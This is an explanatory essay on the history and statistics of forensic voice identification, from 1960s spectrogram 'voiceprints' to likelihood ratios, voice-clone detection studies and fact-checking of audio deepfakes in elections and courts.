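A telephone line can remove the traces that would show which program made a recording, but listeners will still think they recognise the speaker. Courts have argued since the 1960s about how much weight to give that recognition. The best-known part of the dispute concerns experts in forensic phonetics, the study of speech as legal evidence, who named speakers in criminal cases before anyone had measured how often such experts were wrong.

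### The rise of the "voiceprint"

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories invented the sound spectrograph, which prints speech as a picture called a spectrogram. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classified 1944 Bell report by C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp on using spectrograms to recognise speakers in intercepted enemy radio messages. Gray and Kopp wanted examiners to measure many features and listen to the recordings. They also wanted to find out how common each feature was, because recordings of different people may easily share a common feature. The surviving records contain no error rates.

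Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell Laboratories, promoted a much simpler method in 1962. His examiners compared spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side, mainly by eye, and he reported that they were right 99.65% of the time. *Voiceprints, like fingerprints, may be unique and almost unchangeable* (1962) describes a test in which trained people sorted shuffled cards, each showing one spoken word, by speaker. They got more than 97% of about 25,000 decisions right. Kersta later sold a spectrograph under the trade name "Voiceprint" and trained police examiners.

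Sorting the cards was closed-set attribution, because every card belonged to one of the speakers in the pack. In a criminal case, the real speaker may be someone the police have never recorded.

In 1968 Kenneth Stevens and colleagues tested how well people with little training could identify speakers from spectrograms. In closed tests, where every voice belonged to a speaker in the reference set, the false identification rate ranged from 6% to 28%. When some voices came from outside the set, participants often mistook them for speakers in it. They did better when they listened to the recordings instead.

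Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University tested nine of Kersta's trainees. They made errors in about 6% of attempts to pick one speaker out of 50, with individual rates from 0% to 14%. Tosi then ran a larger study with recordings of 250 male students. He gave 29 examiners about a month of training and had them make about 35,000 comparisons by eye alone. They had to reach a decision every time.

| Conditions | All errors | Wrong person identified | Real match missed |
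|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker always in the set, same recording session, isolated words | 0.5% | 0.5% | Not possible |
| Speaker may be absent, different sessions, same sentences | about 15% | about 5% | about 10% |
| Speaker may be absent, different sessions, different sentences | about 18% | about 6% | about 12% |

The first row confirms Kersta's result under conditions like his. The conditions in the other two rows are closer to police work, and the error rates are about 30 times as high. Kersta's figure was therefore probably accurate for the task he set, but it didn't show what error rate to expect in court cases.

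### What the defenders and critics argued

Tosi thought professional examiners would do better than his study suggested. His examiners spent an average of 15 minutes on each comparison and could not listen to the voices. A professional could take as long as necessary, listen to the voices, ask for more samples, and decline to decide. Tosi's examiners had marked about 60% of their wrong answers as uncertain. Yang and colleagues report his team's estimate that, if examiners had been free to give no opinion, false identifications would have fallen from about 6% to 2% and missed matches from 13% to 5%, but the examiners would have decided only 74% of the comparisons.

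Tosi was answering a committee of speech scientists who had objected in 1970 to courts using spectrograms before anyone had validated the method in controlled tests. The committee noted that one person can produce visibly different spectrograms of the same word, while two people can produce similar ones. It also stressed that error rates varied greatly with the task and the recording. Tosi's arguments about professional practice are plausible, but they were predictions, since nobody had tested professionals on disguised voices or on recordings made years apart. An examiner who knows that the police have arrested someone may also be more ready to find a match.

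The dispute was sharpest in *People v. King*, a California case in which Kersta compared his method's accuracy to that of fingerprints. Seven scientists and technical experts testified for the defence, including Louis Gerstman, who had monitored Kersta's work at Bell. The phonetician Peter Ladefoged warned that the court was being asked to accept something like palmistry. Another witness showed that one speaker could produce very different spectrograms without trying to disguise his voice. Kersta admitted that his opinion was entirely subjective, and in 1968 the appeal court rejected the evidence.

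Other courts disagreed. Maine's highest court admitted such evidence in 1978 and left jurors to weigh the gap between experiments and casework. In *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, Morrison and Thompson count 22 published US rulings from 1967 to 1999 that admitted voice comparisons and 15 that excluded them.

### The 1979 report and the FBI's survey

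In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the method, and the Academy's National Research Council set up a committee of eight. According to Koenig's *Results of the National Academy of Sciences' Study*, a summary by an FBI agent, the committee's 1979 report took no position on whether courts should admit the evidence. The committee found that accuracy varied widely with the voices, the equipment, the examiner's skill and what the examiner knew about the case. Existing error rates covered only a few of the combinations of these conditions found in real cases. The committee wanted judges and jurors to hear about these limits if the method was used in court.

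The FBI later surveyed 2,000 comparisons by its own examiners. Yang and colleagues report 0.31% false identifications and 0.53% false eliminations, far below the rates in Tosi's study. But the examiners reached a decision in only 696 of the comparisons (34.8%). If they left the difficult recordings undecided, one would expect low error rates on the rest.

Errors are also hard to count in real cases because investigators, unlike experimenters, don't already know who spoke. They discover an error only if someone later confesses or other evidence turns up. The 1979 committee called it "virtually impossible" to find objective error rates for most of the casework reported to it. If the FBI had learned of only one error in ten, the true rates would have been about 3% and 5%.

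Koenig (1993), in *Selected Topics in Forensic Voice Identification*, called the method "relatively accurate but not conclusive" and said its error rate in most investigations was unknown. For this reason, despite the survey, the FBI used the method only to guide investigations and refused to testify about it. Koenig also described a 1992 Los Angeles threat case in which three certified examiners identified the suspect with high confidence and two others eliminated him, so at least two certified examiners were wrong.

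In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal court in Texas excluded spectrographic evidence offered by the defence, partly because its error rates were unknown and varied with conditions. Morrison and Thompson found no reported case since then in which such evidence had survived a challenge under the same federal standard. Some official bodies elsewhere have kept the older approach. Yang and colleagues cite a forensic science directorate in the Indian state of Maharashtra that describes the voice as having unique characteristics "akin to a fingerprint".

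### Why a voice differs from a fingerprint

The ridges on a finger hardly change during a person's life, and the person can't choose to alter them. Speech, by contrast, is an action, and even if a speaker tries to repeat a sentence exactly, measurements of the two recordings will almost always differ.

Emotion, tiredness, a cold and talking over noise all change a speaker's pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. Age changes a voice more slowly. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels changed substantially between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the late 1960s. A speaker can also whisper, put on an accent or imitate somebody else.

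The circumstances of a recording also affect how a voice sounds. Suppose the police have an intercepted call from a man on a busy street and an interview with a suspect in a small room with hard walls. The call contains traffic noise and lacks the frequencies that the phone line doesn't carry, while the interview contains echoes. The suspect may also speak more formally to a detective than he would to a friend. These differences can make two recordings of the same man seem to come from different people. The phone line can also remove the frequencies that would have distinguished one man's voice from another's.

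Modern speaker recognition programs turn each whole recording into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Yang and colleagues cite one system with an error rate of 0.39% on a standard benchmark, at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. That is close to the 0.35% implied by Kersta's 1962 result, and the same caution applies. These programs do much worse when, for example, one recording contains shouting and the other normal speech.

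### What a likelihood ratio of 100 means

Because voices vary and overlap, a careful examiner does not report a "match". The examiner instead estimates how probable the observed features are under two competing hypotheses and reports the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(features | the suspect spoke) / P(features | someone else in the relevant population spoke)

The numerator of the likelihood ratio measures similarity, and the denominator measures how typical the features are. Morrison and Thompson explain this with hair colour. If a criminal and a suspect both have blond hair, and 80% of people in Stockholm are blond, the likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 80%, or 1.25. Even a perfect match on this feature is therefore almost no evidence that the suspect is the criminal. In Beijing, where blond hair is rare, the same match would be strong evidence.

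The relevant population is everyone who could plausibly be the speaker in the recording. If the speaker is clearly a man with a Boston accent, the examiner should compare him with other men from Boston. Dropping the "r" in "car" is unusual among Americans but not among Bostonians, so comparing him with all American men would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

To get from a likelihood ratio to the probability that the suspect spoke, one also needs the odds before anyone compared the voices:

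odds after = LR × odds before

Suppose a suspect is one of 1,000 people who could have made a threatening call, and the only evidence of who made it is the caller's voice. Before any voice comparison, the odds that the suspect made the call are 1 to 999. A comparison with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. If the ratio is 100 because one person in 100 has the suspect's vocal features, about ten of the other 999 people would fit the recording as well as he does.

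| People who could have made the call | Probability before the comparison | Probability after a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

A juror who hears "100 times more likely" may take it to mean 99% certain, which is right only in the first row. The size of the pool depends on other evidence, such as who had access to the telephone. The examiner normally has no expertise in that evidence, so most specialists in forensic statistics think an examiner should report the ratio and leave the final probability to the court.

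A laboratory can check whether its likelihood ratios are exaggerated by comparing recordings of different people. A ratio of at least 100 means that the result is at least 100 times as probable if the speakers are the same as if they are different. The probabilities of all such results for the same speaker add up to at most 1, so their probabilities for different speakers add up to at most 1/100. Among 10,000 pairs of recordings by different people, about 100 at most should therefore reach a ratio of 100. If 500 do, the laboratory's ratios are too high. The test is informative only if the recordings resemble those in the case.

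### The bin Laden tape

In November 2002, Al Jazeera broadcast an audio tape attributed to Osama bin Laden. US officials were almost certain the voice was his. Researchers at IDIAP, a Swiss institute, then said they were 95% certain it was not.

The 95% figure is a probability about who spoke, so it depends on what one believed beforehand. If the researchers started from even odds, their comparison favoured another speaker by 19 to 1. An intelligence analyst might already have had reasons to think it nine times as likely as not that bin Laden made the tape. With the same comparison, that analyst would be only 68% certain that someone else was speaking. The announcement would have been more useful if it had also given the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the voice evidence separately from prior beliefs.

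The poor quality of such recordings was another obstacle. In Popular Science's *Graphing the Voice of Terror*, the voice examiner Tom Owen showed a reporter a spectrogram so full of background noise that the speech was hard to see. He said that removing the noise would also remove frequencies he needed, and that biometric programs were "designed to work with perfect samples".

Researchers from French-speaking countries and the United States responded to the wider confusion with a joint statement, *Person Authentication by Voice* (Bonastre, Bimbot and colleagues, 2003). They mention "recent events" and conflicting media reports, and probably had the bin Laden tape in mind. They concluded that no scientific process could identify a person from a voice with absolute certainty, because nobody could fully separate the speaker's effect from other effects, especially if the speaker was uncooperative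 or the recording conditions were unknown.

French speech scientists had been making similar objections since 1990, and in 1999 they petitioned for a halt to forensic voice comparisons until they had been validated. The 2003 statement was milder. Some of the researchers who wrote it developed speaker recognition systems themselves, and they accepted that a carefully tested system could help direct an investigation. They also listed conditions under which such systems work better, including that nobody uses a speech synthesiser.

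### The scream in the Zimmerman case

In February 2012, George Zimmerman shot and killed the teenager Trayvon Martin in Sanford, Florida. A neighbour's emergency call recorded someone screaming in the background. Zimmerman claimed self-defence, and the recording would support his claim if the scream was his and undermine it if it was Martin's.

The prosecution wanted two voice experts to testify. Owen, the examiner from the Popular Science article, had used voice-comparison software and concluded that Zimmerman was not the one screaming. The other expert, Alan Reich, attributed screams to Martin. In June 2013, Judge Debra Nelson excluded their testimony because she found no evidence that anyone had tested their techniques and shown them to be reliable.

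Only two people could realistically have screamed, so even a likelihood ratio of 10 would have moved the probability from 50% to 91%. But nobody could justify a figure for that ratio. The usable screams lasted only seconds, reached the telephone from a distance, and contained few of the vowels and consonants an examiner would normally compare. Recordings of the two men speaking calmly were a poor comparison because shouting changes pitch and resonance. To validate a method for this case, someone would have had to record many frightened people screaming in the distance and test whether the method could match the screams to the same people's ordinary speech.

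The jurors instead heard from people who knew the two men. Martin's mother and Zimmerman's mother each said the scream was her own son's. In Koenig's review, people correctly identified familiar voices 92% to 100% of the time, and unfamiliar ones mostly 78% to 83% of the time. But the studies of familiar voices used ordinary or whispered speech, not screams, so they don't show that either mother's identification was reliable.

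Expectation can also mislead listeners. In an experiment Koenig describes, ten people listened to recordings of their co-workers and one man from outside the group. Of the seven listeners who did not know him well, five identified him as a co-worker, and four of those five were experienced phoneticians with doctorates. A witness who expects to hear one of two people may make the same mistake. The jury acquitted Zimmerman, but the verdict did not establish who screamed.

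### A clone is a third hypothesis

In a standard comparison, examiners assess whether the suspect or another person spoke. Voice cloning adds the possibility that a program generated the words in the suspect's voice. Such programs are designed to reproduce the features that voice examiners measure, so a good clone should get a high likelihood ratio for "same speaker".

Take the voicemail in which a chief executive orders an urgent payment. Suppose that, before anyone examines the voice, there is a 50% chance that she left the message, a 40% chance that another person imitated her and a 10% chance that it is a clone. The features found in the comparison are equally probable for her and for a clone, and 100 times as probable for either as for another person.

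| Explanation | Before the comparison | Relative probability of the features | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| She spoke | 50% | 100 | 83% |
| Another person spoke | 40% | 1 | 1% |
| A program cloned her voice | 10% | 100 | 17% |

The comparison almost rules out a human imitator, but the message is still five times as likely to be real as cloned, as it was beforehand. A better comparison of the same kind would not change that ratio. If the examiner left out cloning as an explanation, the probability that she spoke would come out at 99%.

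In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested how this works in practice. They recruited two of the three examiners who routinely did this work in the Czech Republic. One, Examiner A, analysed 20 recordings of four Czech public figures with the usual tools. Each recording had four sentences, of which none, one or all were cloned. The researchers made the clones with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs, using about three minutes of speech from each person.

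| Recordings (four of each) | Likelihood ratios for "same speaker" | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| All cloned, YourTTS | below 1 | 4 |
| All cloned, ElevenLabs | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| One sentence cloned, YourTTS | 215 in one case | 4 |
| One sentence cloned, ElevenLabs | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

All the older system's full clones got ratios below 1, so they failed the comparison. Three of the four full clones from ElevenLabs scored within the range of the genuine recordings, and the examiner flagged only one of those three. One clone that passed had an average pitch of 114 hertz, compared with about 88 for the real speaker. The examiner evidently did not treat this difference as a sign of synthesis, and natural voices vary in pitch.

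Recordings with one cloned sentence are difficult because the software calculates one ratio for the whole recording, and three quarters of the speech really is the suspect's. A forger could therefore change the meaning of a genuine call by replacing a single sentence. The examiner flagged one YourTTS recording despite a ratio of 215 after noticing an artefact between the 13th and 17th seconds, but the method does not give a separate ratio for a few seconds of speech.

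This study shows that clones can deceive examiners even under favourable conditions, but it is too small to show how often they would. The examiner knew that some recordings were synthetic and had been told to consider this, which wouldn't normally happen in casework. The ElevenLabs clones were two years old when the results came out, so current ones may be harder to detect.

### How well people hear a clone

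Malinka and colleagues also had both examiners judge individual sentences by ear, without tools or reference recordings. Among the Czech sentences, Examiner A correctly identified all 16 genuine ones but only 4 of the 16 from full ElevenLabs clones. Examiner B correctly identified all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic.

Either examiner's verdict would have been weak evidence in court. B was only about 1.5 times as likely to call a sentence synthetic when it came from ElevenLabs as when it was genuine. A was only 1.3 times as likely to call a sentence genuine when it was genuine as when it was cloned. Both examiners seemed to know how weak their verdicts were, because neither made an error with high confidence.

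Training helped with some clones. On English sentences from full ElevenLabs clones, the examiners had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.48 for 82 ordinary listeners. With YourTTS the gap was small, with examiners at 0.97 and ordinary listeners at 0.92. On recordings with one YourTTS sentence, the ordinary listeners did better than the examiners.

Other studies of ordinary listeners have had similar results. Yang and colleagues cite two tests in which listeners classified 73% of recordings correctly, one with 529 English and Mandarin speakers and the other with more than 1,200 participants. A combined analysis of earlier research put average accuracy for audio at 62%, based on only eight results. Guessing would usually give 50%. The figures come from different generators, so they don't show whether listeners are getting worse.

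A study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), which used clones of more than 200 people's voices, separates two judgements that these figures combine. According to Yang and colleagues' account of the study, listeners thought a clone and the real person were the same speaker about 80% of the time, but correctly recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. An employee who is sure that a voicemail sounds like the chief executive may well be right about the resemblance, but it isn't good evidence that the chief executive left the message.

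### A second ratio for the recording's origin

An examiner can address the third hypothesis with a second ratio, which compares how probable the features are if this person spoke with how probable they are if a program cloned this person's voice. Yang and colleagues describe research that compares genuine and cloned recordings of the same individual, one speech sound at a time. The differences vary from person to person, so a test designed for the suspect's voice may find signs that a general detector of synthetic speech would miss. In the voicemail example, a second ratio of 10 in favour of real speech would raise the odds of real against cloned speech from 5:1 to 50:1.

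Malinka and colleagues recommend reporting the speaker's identity and the recording's origin as separate conclusions. Before using a detector, a laboratory should test it on real and synthetic speech similar to the recording in language, telephone channel, length and noise level. If it can't obtain such material, it should report the origin as inconclusive. Malinka and colleagues did not test whether this procedure catches more clones, but it would at least prevent a jury from mistaking a high likelihood ratio for proof that a person spoke.

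The same discipline would improve claims about which model wrote a text. An expert who testifies that an anonymous complaint "matches" Claude should also consider whether a similar model, such as Kimi K3, or a human wrote it, just as an expert comparing voices should consider whether a recording is a clone.

Test conditions matter just as much for text. If a court heard about a SynthID-Text detector's 1% false positive target on web pages, but not how often Dao and colleagues saw the detector flag human-written code, it would be in the same position as a court that heard Kersta's 99.65% figure.

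A published error rate also needs to come with the share of cases left undecided. Suppose one text detector judges every essay and has a 3% error rate, while another has a 1% error rate but gives no verdict on two thirds of the essays. The second may be the better choice for a university that wants to avoid false accusations. But the university can't compare the two fairly unless it knows how the first detector performs on the essays that the second one judged.

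## Debunking a fake when its source is unknown

If a video supposedly shows last week's flood in Manila, but the same footage was online three years ago, the claim is false no matter who filmed it. Fact-checkers look for details they can check against evidence outside the file, and some types of media contain many more such details than others.

### Pictures and video

Fact-checkers usually begin with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture or of single frames from a video. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for investigative journalists, describes a video in which a top general seemed to denounce President Volodymyr Zelensky. The Ukrainian group StopFake found that someone had added false images and sound to a real video of the general from the year before. An original like that is about the best evidence a fact-checker can publish,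 because anyone can compare the two versions.

If no earlier copy turns up, the checker can compare buildings, road signs and hills with maps and satellite images, and the sky with weather records. On level ground, shadows show how high the sun was:

tan(sun's angle above the horizon) = height of an object / length of its shadow

Suppose a video supposedly filmed in London in late December shows a two-metre post with a two-metre shadow. Equal lengths mean the sun was 45° above the horizon. In London in late December, the sun reaches only about 15° at noon, so the post's shadow would be more than seven metres long. The shadow doesn't show whether the date is wrong, the place is wrong or the scene was never real, but the claim is false in each case.

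Public events also leave evidence on other cameras. Hundreds of people would see an explosion in a city centre, and some of them would film it, so a forger would have to invent consistent footage from several angles. The existence of only one clip is a reason for doubt. This test doesn't work for a private meeting with one phone in the room.

Checks like these should stay useful longer than a search for visual flaws, because a forger with a better generator still has to get the sun over London right. StopFake's co-founder Olga Yurkova goes through videos frame by frame to see whether the speaker's expression fits the words, but better generators leave fewer mismatches. According to WFAE's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), the forensic expert Hany Farid says deepfakes now evade tools he created.

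### Sound recordings

A sound recording has no buildings or shadows to examine, but a checker can listen for background noise that doesn't fit the supposed place, such as a station announcement in a private office, and for sudden changes in the background that suggest a cut. Some fakes are made without AI. Channel 4 News examined a recording released by Israel's military, supposedly of Hamas operatives discussing a hospital explosion in Gaza, and concluded that it was probably two separate recordings edited together.

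Speech habits can also expose a fake. StopFake played a supposed recording of Joe Biden to several Americans, who immediately noticed that the vowel in "patriot" was wrong. This check works mostly on crude fakes, and GIJN warns against reading too much into oddities. A real speaker may sound unnatural when reading a script under pressure, and compression can cause glitches in a genuine file.

In 2024, before a state election in Maharashtra, India's ruling party, the BJP, shared voice clips supposedly of the opposition politicians Supriya Sule and Nana Patole. Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, heard unnatural pauses and a robotic tone, and found that the voice differed from Sule's in interviews. The news site The Wire put four clips through a detector, Candid.Technology reported. The detector found substantial evidence of AI in three clips but little in the other, which lasted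 five seconds. The state's deputy chief minister said he recognised the voices. The pauses and his recognition of the voices are both weak evidence, so the case for fakery depended mainly on the detector and the comparison with interviews.

Short clips are a problem in video too. Rakesh Dubbudu, who founded the Indian fact-checking site Factly, says in Magzter's *INSIDE INDIAS ATTEMPT TO TAME DEEPFAKES* that existing detectors can't prove that a clip shorter than ten seconds is synthetic.

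Journalists also can't prove that a politician never said something. GIJN advises them to lead their story with a verified recording of the politician speaking on the same subject. That gives readers something true, but it does little to rebut a supposed leak, because people may say different things in private.

### When the author of a text matters

Text usually makes claims that a checker can test directly. If a post says that a city's tap water is poisoned, laboratory tests will show whether the claim is true, even if no one knows whether a chatbot or a person wrote the post.

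The origin matters when the claim is about authorship, as with a forged letter. Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026) concerns a supposed conversation on October 16 between the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Both governments say the transcript is fake. A checker can find out whether the two men spoke that day and whether the transcript mentions anything that had not yet happened. But if they did speak, a typed transcript has no voice to analyze, and the people who know what was said would have a reason to deny a real leak.

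A hotel review can describe the breakfast accurately and still deceive readers if its writer never stayed there. The claim to check is that the writer was a guest, which the review implies and only booking records can confirm. Knowing that a chatbot wrote the review doesn't help much, since real guests use chatbots too. A university likewise needs to know who did the work on a student's essay, even if every fact in it is correct.

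### How well people judge by themselves

Most people who encounter a fake have only their own eyes and ears to judge it with. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five preregistered experiments, with 2,215 participants, on how well people can detect fakes this way.

The first experiment used 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Half were real. In the other half, a voice actor spoke invented words and software adjusted the president's lips. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, a recording, a silent video or a video with sound. Participants knew that half were fake and learned the answer after each guess.

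The fakes in the last experiment had synthetic voices. Without mentioning fakery, the researchers asked participants only what came to mind, then counted how many answers expressed suspicion.

| Medium | Correct when asked | Fakes that aroused suspicion unprompted | Real speeches that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 81% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 32.4% | 6% |

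In the first experiment, silent video scored 64%, between transcripts and audio. People therefore judged mainly by how the presidents spoke and hardly at all by what they said.

The unprompted results are much less encouraging for audio. Participants were about five times as likely to suspect a fake video as a real one, but only 1.5 times as likely to suspect a fake audio recording as a real one, the same ratio as for transcripts. Someone who hears a clip on a messaging app hasn't been told to expect a fake either.

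Fakes with synthetic voices were also harder to recognise than those voiced by actors. In an experiment using only videos, participants identified 83% of fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one. In another, where all the fakes had synthetic voices, hearing a speech instead of reading it raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with 24 in the first experiment. The synthetic voices probably explain part of the difference, but these participants also got no feedback and didn't know how many speeches were fake.

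That experiment varied the share of fakes between 20% and 80%. Participants who saw mostly fakes were slightly less inclined to call any given speech fake, so they had not noticed that most of the speeches were fake.

The remaining experiment used genuine footage, half of it with an actor's voice in place of the president's. Participants recognised the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone but 75% of the time when they could also see the video, so the real footage made the false voice more believable. Forgers have used this method, for example by laying fake audio calling for a boycott of Pakistan's 2024 election over a real clip of a candidate.

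### What the combined studies show

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The preprint's title, *As good as chance*, is stronger than its figures support. The 95% interval for audio runs from 38% to 83%, so listeners may do worse than guessing or quite well.

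In a newer analysis of still pictures of faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants. They found almost the same average accuracy, 56.1%, but reported it as better than chance. The disagreement hardly matters to someone looking at a picture online, because a person who is right 56% of the time would misjudge 44 of 100 faces, six fewer than by tossing a coin.

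Stockner and colleagues also found that people judge real faces more accurately than fake ones, which suggests that they tend to assume a picture is genuine. Training and similar aids raised accuracy to about 62% in that analysis and to 65% in a broader one by Diel and colleagues.

Groh and colleagues' figures are well above these averages. Most people have heard Trump and Biden speak for many hours, while detection experiments often use strangers' faces. The results for Trump and Biden are therefore weak evidence of how well listeners would judge an unfamiliar local official.

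### A listener's guess and public proof

Fact-checkers consider audio the hardest medium to debunk, which seems odd if sound and pictures help people judge. Shirin Anlen, who manages the Deepfakes Rapid Response project at the human rights group WITNESS, told GIJN that audio fakes appear to be the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. The project sends suspicious clips to about 40 experts, and four of six important cases it investigated in depth were audio.

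The two findings are about different tasks. Groh and colleagues measured whether people's private guesses matched what the researchers already knew. A fact-checker has to persuade strangers, including some who want the recording to be real, and those strangers can't check a claim like "it doesn't sound like him."

In the video experiment, participants called 72% of synthetic-voice fakes fake, but also 14% of real speeches. They were therefore about five times as likely to call a speech fake when it was. A listener's suspicion can help an editor decide which clip to investigate first, but it falls far short of proof. Polling a hundred listeners wouldn't provide proof either, because they hear the same sounds and tend to make the same mistakes. The real video that participants misjudged most often showed Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev near a live microphone. They evidently found a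 candid remark hard to believe, so listeners may also misjudge real leaked recordings, most of which consist of candid remarks.

Fact-checkers can show the public more evidence against a fake video than against fake audio. The unaltered clip or an impossible shadow persuades people who can't judge voices and don't trust the newsroom. With audio, the public often has to take an expert's word, and experts may disagree.

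### Three disputed recordings

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a clip spread in which the liberal candidate Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both denied it at once, and several fact-checking organisations agreed that it was fake, according to the press freedom group IPI. The clip was a still picture of the two with poor sound and with subtitles that let people follow the conversation without hearing the voices well enough to judge whether they were real.

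The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reports that Štefan Harabin, a former president of Slovakia's Supreme Court, posted the clip to more than 10,000 followers on Telegram. Slovak law restricts election coverage in the last two days before a vote, so journalists had little chance to publish a rebuttal. Debunking failed more because they lacked time and access to an audience than because they lacked evidence.

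Šimečka lost to the pro-Russian Robert Fico, and both The Dial and GIJN say the fake helped decide the result. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) are rightly sceptical of this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Šimečka's lead in the exit polls may have been an illusion, because distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. More than half of Slovaks already believed false stories about election manipulation, so the clip repeated what many of them thought was true. Nobody has measured how many votes it changed.

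In April 2023 a BJP politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu released two recordings supposedly of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the state's finance minister. The voice in one, a noisy 26-second clip, accused his party colleagues of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. The voice in the other, a much clearer 56-second clip, criticised his party and praised the BJP. Thiaga Rajan said the recordings were fabricated. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) reports what three teams of analysts found.

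| Team | Noisy clip | Clear clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Inconclusive | Authentic |
| University of Naples | Opening authentic, the rest uncertain because of noise | Authentic |
| Reality Defender | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

Reality Defender noticed that several words in the noisy clip were lost, as if a voice converter had failed to pronounce them, but said a forger might have done this deliberately to make the clip seem real. A flaw that could be either a software failure or a trick can't do much to convince a sceptic. The Naples team compared both clips with 50 minutes of Thiaga Rajan's speeches, but noise could have caused the mismatch it found.

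The agreement on the clear clip is much stronger evidence, because three teams reached it with different methods. One of DeepMedia's reasons is weaker now, though. Its chief executive argued in 2023 that no system at the time could easily produce English with that southern Indian accent. Even if the clear clip is real, the noisy one could still be fake, since someone with one real recording could release a fake alongside it.

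In October 2026, about three weeks before the US midterm elections, an X user posted a 47-second recording of a phone call about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. A woman on the call confirms that she is at the Lindner Center of Hope, a mental health clinic in Ohio, and says Talarico left that evening. He had been out of public view for nine days, and his office had said he had the flu. According to Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026), the clinic said it had never treated him, and he said he had never been to Ohio.

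Comparing the recording with Talarico's voice would have been pointless, because he doesn't speak in it. The woman's voice could be cloned, or she could be an actor or a real employee who misread a screen, and the claim about Talarico would be false in each case. The clinic's denial is stronger evidence than Talarico's, because a clinic protecting a real patient could have declined to comment. His appearance at a music festival in Austin on October 9 is weak evidence against the claim, because according to the X post he had left the clinic earlier that week.

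Saul (2026), in *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't*, treats the scandal as false but still asks whether this was the AI election deception "we've been waiting for". The clinic could say whether the claim about it was true without any audio analysis, because that question was separate from where the recording came from.

### What a watermark changes

The picture of Mitch McConnell on life support was far easier to debunk than the 82 seconds of audio that Rest of World had checked, because the picture carried a SynthID watermark. Anyone with the file can now repeat the watermark check on Google's public site. Rest of World needed three teams of specialists for the audio, and they agreed on only 56 of the 82 seconds.

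Other detectors can help with images too. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Trump, Netanyahu, Macron, Other World Leaders with Tape* (2026) reports that three online tools judged a collage of six leaders with tape on their phones to be AI-generated. Matching verdicts are stronger evidence when the tools look for different things, such as a watermark and a forensic trace, than when they were all trained on similar images.

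A watermark would have helped in Slovakia only if the forger had used a service that added one and it was still detectable despite the poor sound. The absence of a watermark could not have shown that the clear Tamil Nadu clip was real, because a recording without one may still be synthetic.

### Calling real evidence fake

People accused on the basis of a genuine recording can exploit that gap. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". In September 2025, Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI after his own team had indicated it was real, according to the headline of an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026). In *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, Mbofana (2026) complains that prominent Zimbabweans almost always dismiss leaked recordings as voice clones. His column doesn't establish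 which recordings were real, so some of those denials may be true.

A denial on its own is weak evidence that a recording is fake. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reports that Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass said on December 4, 2026, that a clip imitating her voice was AI-generated. She may well be right, but somebody caught on a real recording would have reason to say the same. If everyone denied fake recordings and 80% of people denied real ones, a denial would be only 1.25 times as likely for a fake recording as for a real one.

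A false denial can be useful in court even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who says that someone cloned the voice in a video of him giving an unlawful order. The claim need not persuade the judges "to have procedural value", because the prosecution may still have to spend time and money on experts to answer it.

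Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether false denials work on voters. Participants read about a real, embarrassing statement by one of four politicians, or watched a video of it. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. In the reply, the politician also either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

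After a written story, either reply raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first study, the share of participants who would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. After a video, the replies did not significantly raise support in three of four tests. In the other test, from November 2022, the reply blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the results for audiovisual evidence inconclusive, which seems fair, since the one positive result is also one of the two most recent.

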